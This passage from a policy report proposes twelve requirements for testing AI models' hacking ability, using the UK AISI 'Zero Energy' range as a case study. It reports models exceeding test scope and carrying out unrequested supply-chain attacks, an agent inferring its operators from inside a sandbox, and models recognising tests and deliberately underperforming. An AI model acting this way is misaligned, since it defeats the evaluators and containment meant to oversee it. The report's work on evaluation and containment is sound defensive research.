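The practices are voluntary and, according to the agencies, not legal guidance. But lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. If a court adopted that benchmark, a company that ignored the practices could be held liable after an accident, even though no regulator can fine it for doing so.

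NIST is working on further guidance. On 2 November it released a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The agency plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to responding to cyber incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says one part would cover attacks on AI systems and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST also wants a group of developers and evaluators to work on monitoring and containing agents, and it may revise its guide to keeping logs. Better logs would make it easier to check what went wrong in an incident and whether a test score was genuine.

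### Guidance on measurement

UK AISI has published more than the US agencies about how to measure hacking ability. It issued a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities in November 2024 and a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. In its statement of 12 October 2026, AISI named the technical practices it considers most urgent and explained how it will develop them with industry. Together these documents cover much of what a measurement standard would need, but AISI can't compel labs to follow its advice, so they can adopt only the parts they like.

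Government institutes work on common testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network continued to outline best practice and discussed open questions in AI measurement. In 2025, institutes ran a joint exercise in testing AI agents, which covered cybersecurity threats, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Such exercises are a useful check on written guidance because institutes may agree on a method and still get different results when they apply it.

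The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. In June 2026 its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that cyber evaluations needed harder benchmarks, tasks based on realistic threats, and studies of how much models help human attackers.

All six members have agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole asked the government to strengthen existing information-sharing channels rather than build new ones, and to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Information sharing differs from incident reporting. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe sharing as a continuous exchange for collective learning,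 and reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority.

Private sharing may encourage companies to be frank, but victims and customers cannot rely on it. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The Forum's channel also excludes non-members such as xAI. Because the Forum depends on its members for support, it would find it hard to punish them.

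### What covers each part of a standard

| Part | Legal duties | Voluntary instruments | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | EU: evaluate with state-of-the-art protocols. California: disclose how catastrophic risks were assessed | EU Code of Practice; classified US tests; guidance from AISI, the international network and the Forum | EU: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. California: up to $1 million per violation. Voluntary instruments: no direct fine |
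| Containment | EU: secure the model itself, which does not directly protect outsiders from it. US hacking law generally requires intent | The ten US practices | No fine for a badly contained test as such; possible lawsuits after harm |
| Reporting | EU: serious incidents. California: a narrow class of critical incidents. New York: from January 2027. Australia: planned | The ten US practices; the Forum's private sharing agreement | EU and California: as above. New York, as announced: up to $1 million, then $3 million. Australia: not settled by early October |
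| Outside checking | EU: the Commission can test a model. California: disclose the role of outside evaluators | White House accord; EU Code of Practice; US government tests; the ten US practices | EU: fines for refusing access. California: as above. Accord: none |

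## What would an adequate standard contain?

An adequate standard would attach a pass condition to each requirement, so that an outsider could tell whether a test had met it. The rules in force rarely do this. EU law, for example, requires tests that reflect the "state of the art" without defining that term. Twelve requirements would cover measurement, containment, reporting and outside checking. Nearly all have a precedent in proposals for AI or in how older industries run tests.

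### What the test has to prove

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a lab could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote it at UK AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The template covers part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

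The lab begins with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It then picks the easiest ways the model could cause harm. Each consists of an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones. Next, the lab chooses tests that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag tasks, and gives evidence that they are a good indicator of real skill. Finally, it runs the tests, and the claim holds if the non-expert, with the model's help, still performs worse than someone at the next level of skill, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

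The lab also has to list "defeaters", which are reasons the conclusion might not follow from the evidence. For example, the tasks in a hacking test might be unlike real attacks, or the harness might have held the model back. Goemans and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to list new kinds of attack in advance, so the lab has to watch for them after release and revise its argument if they appear.

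OpenAI can't make this argument for its strongest models, since it rates them Critical. The template is still useful because it makes the lab state exactly what it is claiming, and showing that a model can't carry out an attack takes far more evidence than showing that it can.

Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on acceptable risk because they think nobody can yet reliably measure a model against one. A standard can still put numbers on the quality of a test without defining how much risk is acceptable.

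### What older testing practice offers

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratories that test products or calibrate instruments. National bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, accredit laboratories against it. A laboratory has to show that its methods work, evaluate the uncertainty of its results, keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test, and check its performance against that of other laboratories. If it finds a fault in its work, it has to consider the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, tell its customers.

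All of this also applies to cyber evaluations. But ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't specify which tests to run, so an accredited laboratory could competently measure the wrong thing. It also suits objects that don't react to testing, such as steel bars, whereas a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

CREST, a non-profit, accredits companies that sell penetration tests, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses in a client's systems. It also examines individual testers and handles complaints about its members. A similar scheme would help labs and governments choose competent evaluators. It would need new exams, because someone who is excellent at breaking into networks may be poor at getting a language model to do it.

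The closest precedents for testing with realistic attacks are CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme for financial firms, and TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework. Testers study the groups likely to attack a particular firm, then imitate their attacks on its live systems. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test, so the defenders respond as they would to a real intrusion. If the testers get stuck, TIBER-EU lets the control group give them a recorded "leg-up", such as extra access.

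Cyber evaluations can copy penetration tests in using realistic attackers, not warning defenders and recording any help the attacker gets, but they should not attack live systems. A penetration tester's client trusts the attacker and wants to learn about the target, whereas someone running a cyber evaluation wants to learn about the attacker, an AI model they can't yet trust, as the attacks on real organisations in 2026 showed.

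### The twelve requirements

The numbers in these conditions are starting points, which testers should revise as they gain experience.

1. **A stated attacker and harm.** A score means little until someone says whom the ability would help, and to do what. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from a Washington think tank, compares an attacker's skills, money and access to a partly built ladder. A model adds rungs, so it may put a serious attack within reach of a criminal group while changing little for a state. In some cases, the attacker is the model itself. To pass, the tester must write down the attacker, its existing resources, the target, the harm and the result that would cross the lab's threshold, all before the first run.

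2. **Targets with active defenses and no planted route.** Real companies may have people who respond to alarms, and nobody has arranged a way in for the attacker. Removing the planted route has a drawback, however. If every model fails, the tester can't tell whether the models are weak or the network has no way through. To pass, the tests must include a target with no planted route and a security team, human or automated, that can shut the model out. The tester must also run the model without defenders, since many small firms have none. A claim that a model can't succeed should count only on targets that some person or other model has beaten.

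3. **A minimum elicitation effort.** A poor harness or a small token budget can make a capable model look weak. To support a claim that a model can't do something, the tester must use a version that doesn't refuse, try harnesses from at least two separate teams, and keep doubling the token budget until a doubling brings no further progress. A range without a planted route has no planned steps to count, so the tester should hide markers in it, as Irregular does, to see how far a failing model got. A claim that a model can do something needs no minimum effort, but the tester must report what it used.

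4. **Enough runs, with uncertainty.** If a model fails 29 independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 10%. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 failures. To pass, the tester must set the number of runs in advance, account for every run, including interrupted ones, and publish a confidence interval. Runs must not share files, accounts or notes, because one agent's discovery could then help the others.

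5. **Review for rule-breaking.** To pass, people must review every successful run and a random sample of failures. The tester publishes one score that includes successes gained by breaking the rules and another that counts them as failures. If the two scores fall on different sides of a threshold, the tester must remove the shortcut and run the task again. On a target without a planted route, the rules also have to say which machines belong to the simulated company and which are test equipment, because every successful route will be one that the designers didn't plan.

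6. **Staying in scope, measured as a separate result.** After AISI's July incident, some observers argued that evaluators shouldn't be surprised when models break into real systems to reach a goal that involves hacking, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This is a fair objection to a test with vague instructions, and AISI's gave no rules for using the internet. To pass, the tester must list the permitted targets and actions, give the model a way to end the run, and report the share of runs in which it tried to go further, including failed attempts.

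7. **Containment verified before each run.** In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on their research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A sandbox can therefore leak information inward even if it blocks traffic outward, which may help a model recognise that it is in a test. To pass, an automatic check must try to reach an outside address from every machine before each run, and block the run if it succeeds. Someone who didn't build the environment must also inspect each new configuration, including what a model could learn from it, and rehearse a shutdown.

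8. **A record of versions and settings.** The SC Media commentary proposes a dated record of the harness version, the network access that was actually in force, the list of targets, the model and safeguard settings, and whether the tester shared the environment with other customers. It would also identify the stored evidence. Small differences can matter, as when a later saved version of Claude Mythos Preview outdid the first on AISI's ranges. To pass, the tester must be able to list every run that used a faulty configuration within two working days of discovering the fault.

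9. **A common reporting form.** CSIS wants evaluators to disclose a test's limitations rather than present the score as a complete measure of risk. A common form would make omissions easier to notice. To pass, the tester must publish the claim, starting access, active and disabled defenses, harness, token budget, runs, uncertainty, median cost and time, rule-breaking and scope results. If it withholds an entry, it must say why.

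10. **An independent check.** To pass, a reviewer who neither built the test nor has other business with the lab must see the transcripts, rescore a sample and publish a conclusion without needing the lab's approval. If the result decides whether a model has crossed a lab's highest threshold, a second tester should also run the model on different targets. Using the same target would repeat any mistake in its design.

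11. **Incident reporting.** Many contracts require a tester to notify a customer only if something goes wrong in that customer's own test. SC Media proposes extending this to any serious defect in a shared environment or service that the customer's runs used, even if the defect came to light in someone else's test. Customers could also ask the tester to check their past runs against the faulty configuration. To pass, the tester must notify affected outsiders within a day of identifying them, warn its customers, and later publish how many runs it searched and how many were affected.

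12. **An expiry date or retest trigger.** *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. EU rules require selected financial firms to undergo tests like TIBER-EU's at least every three years, which would be far too slow for AI. A demonstrated ability doesn't expire, but a failure may stop being informative once someone builds a better harness. To pass, a claim that a model can't do something must lapse after three months, or sooner if a new version, a more effective harness or a fault in the test appears.

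### Would Zero Energy pass?

The same runs of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, can be enough evidence for one claim but not for another. The table assesses the claim that both Astra models can take over the range's protected network from their starting position. "Not reported" means press accounts of AISI's findings don't mention the point.

| Requirement | What AISI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and harm | Set a clear goal and starting position; a specific attacker and a threshold score not reported | Partly |
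| Targets | No planted route; automatic protection but no security team | Partly |
| Elicitation | Safeguards off; enough tokens for repeated success | Yes |
| Runs and uncertainty | 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 completed; disclosed one interrupted run; interval not reported | Mostly |
| Rule-breaking | Required the correct password hash; reviews transcripts for its published capability tests | Probably |
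| Staying in scope | Monitored the models' actions; number of attempts to leave the test not reported | Not shown |
| Containment | Kept the range offline; checks before each run not reported | Partly |
| Versions and settings | Disclosed GPT-6.2 Astra's test dates, missing patches and disabled protections | Mostly |
| Reporting form | Gave median times and costs, and many caveats; no common form exists | Mostly |
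| Independent check | Works independently of OpenAI; a repeat by another tester not reported | Partly |
| Incident reporting | Disclosed the router fault; incidents outside the range not reported | Yes, as far as known |
| Expiry or retest | Plans a new version; expiry date not reported | Partly |

The claim about Astra is therefore well supported as a statement of ability, even though the test doesn't meet every requirement. More elicitation could only strengthen the claim. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI gave the models the objective without hints, so they almost certainly found the route themselves.

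The runs would not support the broader claim that the models can break into such a company from outside. The router fault worked like a leg-up in TIBER-EU, except that it was unintended. AISI would have to repeat the runs from outside to support that claim, as it plans to do.

It is harder to decide whether exploiting the router broke the rules. A real attacker would also use a badly configured router. Using this one broke no rule if it was part of the simulated company, but was a shortcut if it was test equipment. AISI reasonably describes the fault as a head start, but a rule written beforehand would have settled the question.

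Under the standard, AISI could not conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol can't solve Zero Energy, and AISI doesn't claim this. Before the Astra runs, nobody knew of a complete route to the goal, so Sol's failure alone would have revealed little. Astra's success showed that a route existed, which made Sol's failure more informative. But AISI would still need more runs, another harness and a larger budget to conclude that Sol can't solve it.

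AISI could meet much of the requirement for active defenses by adding a security team to this range. As in TIBER-EU, the team shouldn't know when an attack will start. AISI could compare the model's success rate with and without defenders, and measure how far it gets before the team detects it. AISI could also add Guile, Booz Allen's product for deceiving attacking agents, and independently test the company's claims about it.

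An adequate standard would measure how often a model tries to exceed the limits of its test. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI monitored the models separately to keep them within the test, which helps with containment but doesn't provide that rate. In other AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out complete supply-chain attacks that nobody requested, so its perfect score on Zero Energy is no evidence that it stays within limits. GPT-6.2 Astra needs its own measurement, and even a good result would need careful interpretation because, according to thezvi, OpenAI's system card reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

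**The version tested.** OpenAI has pointed out that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the public product has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Stricter safeguards don't invalidate a test of underlying ability, but a change to the model itself could affect the result. OpenAI could settle the question by telling AISI whether the two versions have the same weights.

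### Would the standard be out of date within months?

The tests in a standard would become outdated, but most of the requirements should last longer. Any standard that named Zero Energy as its official test would already need revision. ISO/IEC 17025 avoids this problem by setting requirements for laboratories without fixing the methods. A cyber standard could likewise keep its targets in a separate list, which testers could update without revising the rules on runs, records or containment.

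Setting a standard is harder when testers run out of difficult targets. AISI has built a series of harder ranges since April, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but Zero Energy was the hardest. If a model solves every available test, the lab should presume that it has crossed the highest threshold those tests were meant to inform, rather than wait for a harder test. The lab could rebut this presumption with other evidence. Some models would get stronger safeguards than they needed, but labs would also have a reason to help pay for harder tests.

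The numbers in the standard could also become outdated. If harnesses improve quickly, three months may be too long for a claim of inability to stay valid. A small technical committee should be able to shorten that period without a new law or a new agreement among the labs.

### Would publication help attackers?

CSIS proposes that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for an audit without publishing instructions that would enable misuse. The reporting form follows this principle because none of its entries requires developers to describe an attack path.

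The Zero Energy findings show how much can be published safely. Help Net Security reported that the models drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography, without giving the steps of an attack. It also reported the defenses, the disabled protections and the typical cost. These details let a security team judge how closely the range resembles its own network.

Publishing a low price still carries some risk, because it can alert criminals to an attack that may be worth attempting. But defenders need this information too. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That warning would have been much less persuasive without evidence of what the models could do.

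### Would it shut out small testers?

Computing costs alone shouldn't make such a standard impractical. Running Zero Energy 59 times would cost about $10,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price of $168 per run. A model that fails would probably cost more to test, since failed runs can use the whole budget, and testing with two harnesses would double the cost. But building a good target is the larger expense, and it took AISI five months.

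Free software can reduce the work of setting up a range. Palmer and Chen's *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs*, a guide from the security company Elastic, uses a tool called Ludus to build a network of virtual machines from one configuration file, then adds Elastic's software to monitor them. AISI has released its testing framework, a sandboxing toolkit and dozens of ready-made evaluations. None of this provides an original target. The guide's Active Directory lab, for example, comes with deliberate weaknesses, so it wouldn't meet the requirement for an unplanted route.

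Small testers could instead specialise. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory can seek accreditation for only particular kinds of test. One firm could check containment, another could review transcripts, and a university group could study elicitation. Each would need to meet only the requirements for its own work, while the AI lab would remain responsible for meeting all twelve.

Shared ranges would also help. CSIS wants Congress to fund secure cyber ranges and access for independent evaluators. Help Net Security reports that Hack The Box already sells access to a commercial range with thousands of targets. Irregular's faulty scenario showed that sharing ranges makes traceable records and prompt warnings more important.

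Proving a model harmless would still be expensive for a small developer. The standard could offer a cheaper option by letting the developer apply the stronger protections without proving that they are necessary. That wouldn't work for a developer that wants to let anyone download its model, since it can't control what users do afterward. In that case, thorough tests are worth requiring even if they delay the release.

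### Would labs train to the test?

Labs usually want high benchmark scores, and a model that has seen the tasks in training may score well without being able to handle new ones. GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on the rebuilt ExploitBench suggests this can happen. But training on many varied hacking tasks could also make a model a better attacker, in which case the higher score would be correct.

A lab can benefit from a low score on a test used to set a danger threshold, because a high score may require costly safeguards or delay a release. The lab could train a model to refuse or fail tasks that resemble the official test while leaving much of its ability intact. Ordinary safety training on similar requests could have the same effect unintentionally. Testing a version without refusal training helps, but only if the tester can confirm that the version had none.

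Testers can reduce both problems by keeping some targets private and changing them often. Hack The Box says it continuously updates the targets in its range, and a tool like Ludus could generate many networks from altered configuration files. At least some variants should need a different solution, because a model could still use a memorised route if only the names and addresses changed. Testers should also keep a few old targets in use, since a large gap between a model's scores on old and new targets may suggest memorisation.

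A model can still recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, even when the targets are private. AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting this, but the standard shouldn't depend on any one of them. A claim that a model can't do something should also draw on evidence from outside the test, such as the model's performance in legitimate security work. If a model routinely finds serious flaws for defenders but fails much easier tasks in an evaluation, the tester should reject the claim until someone can explain the difference.
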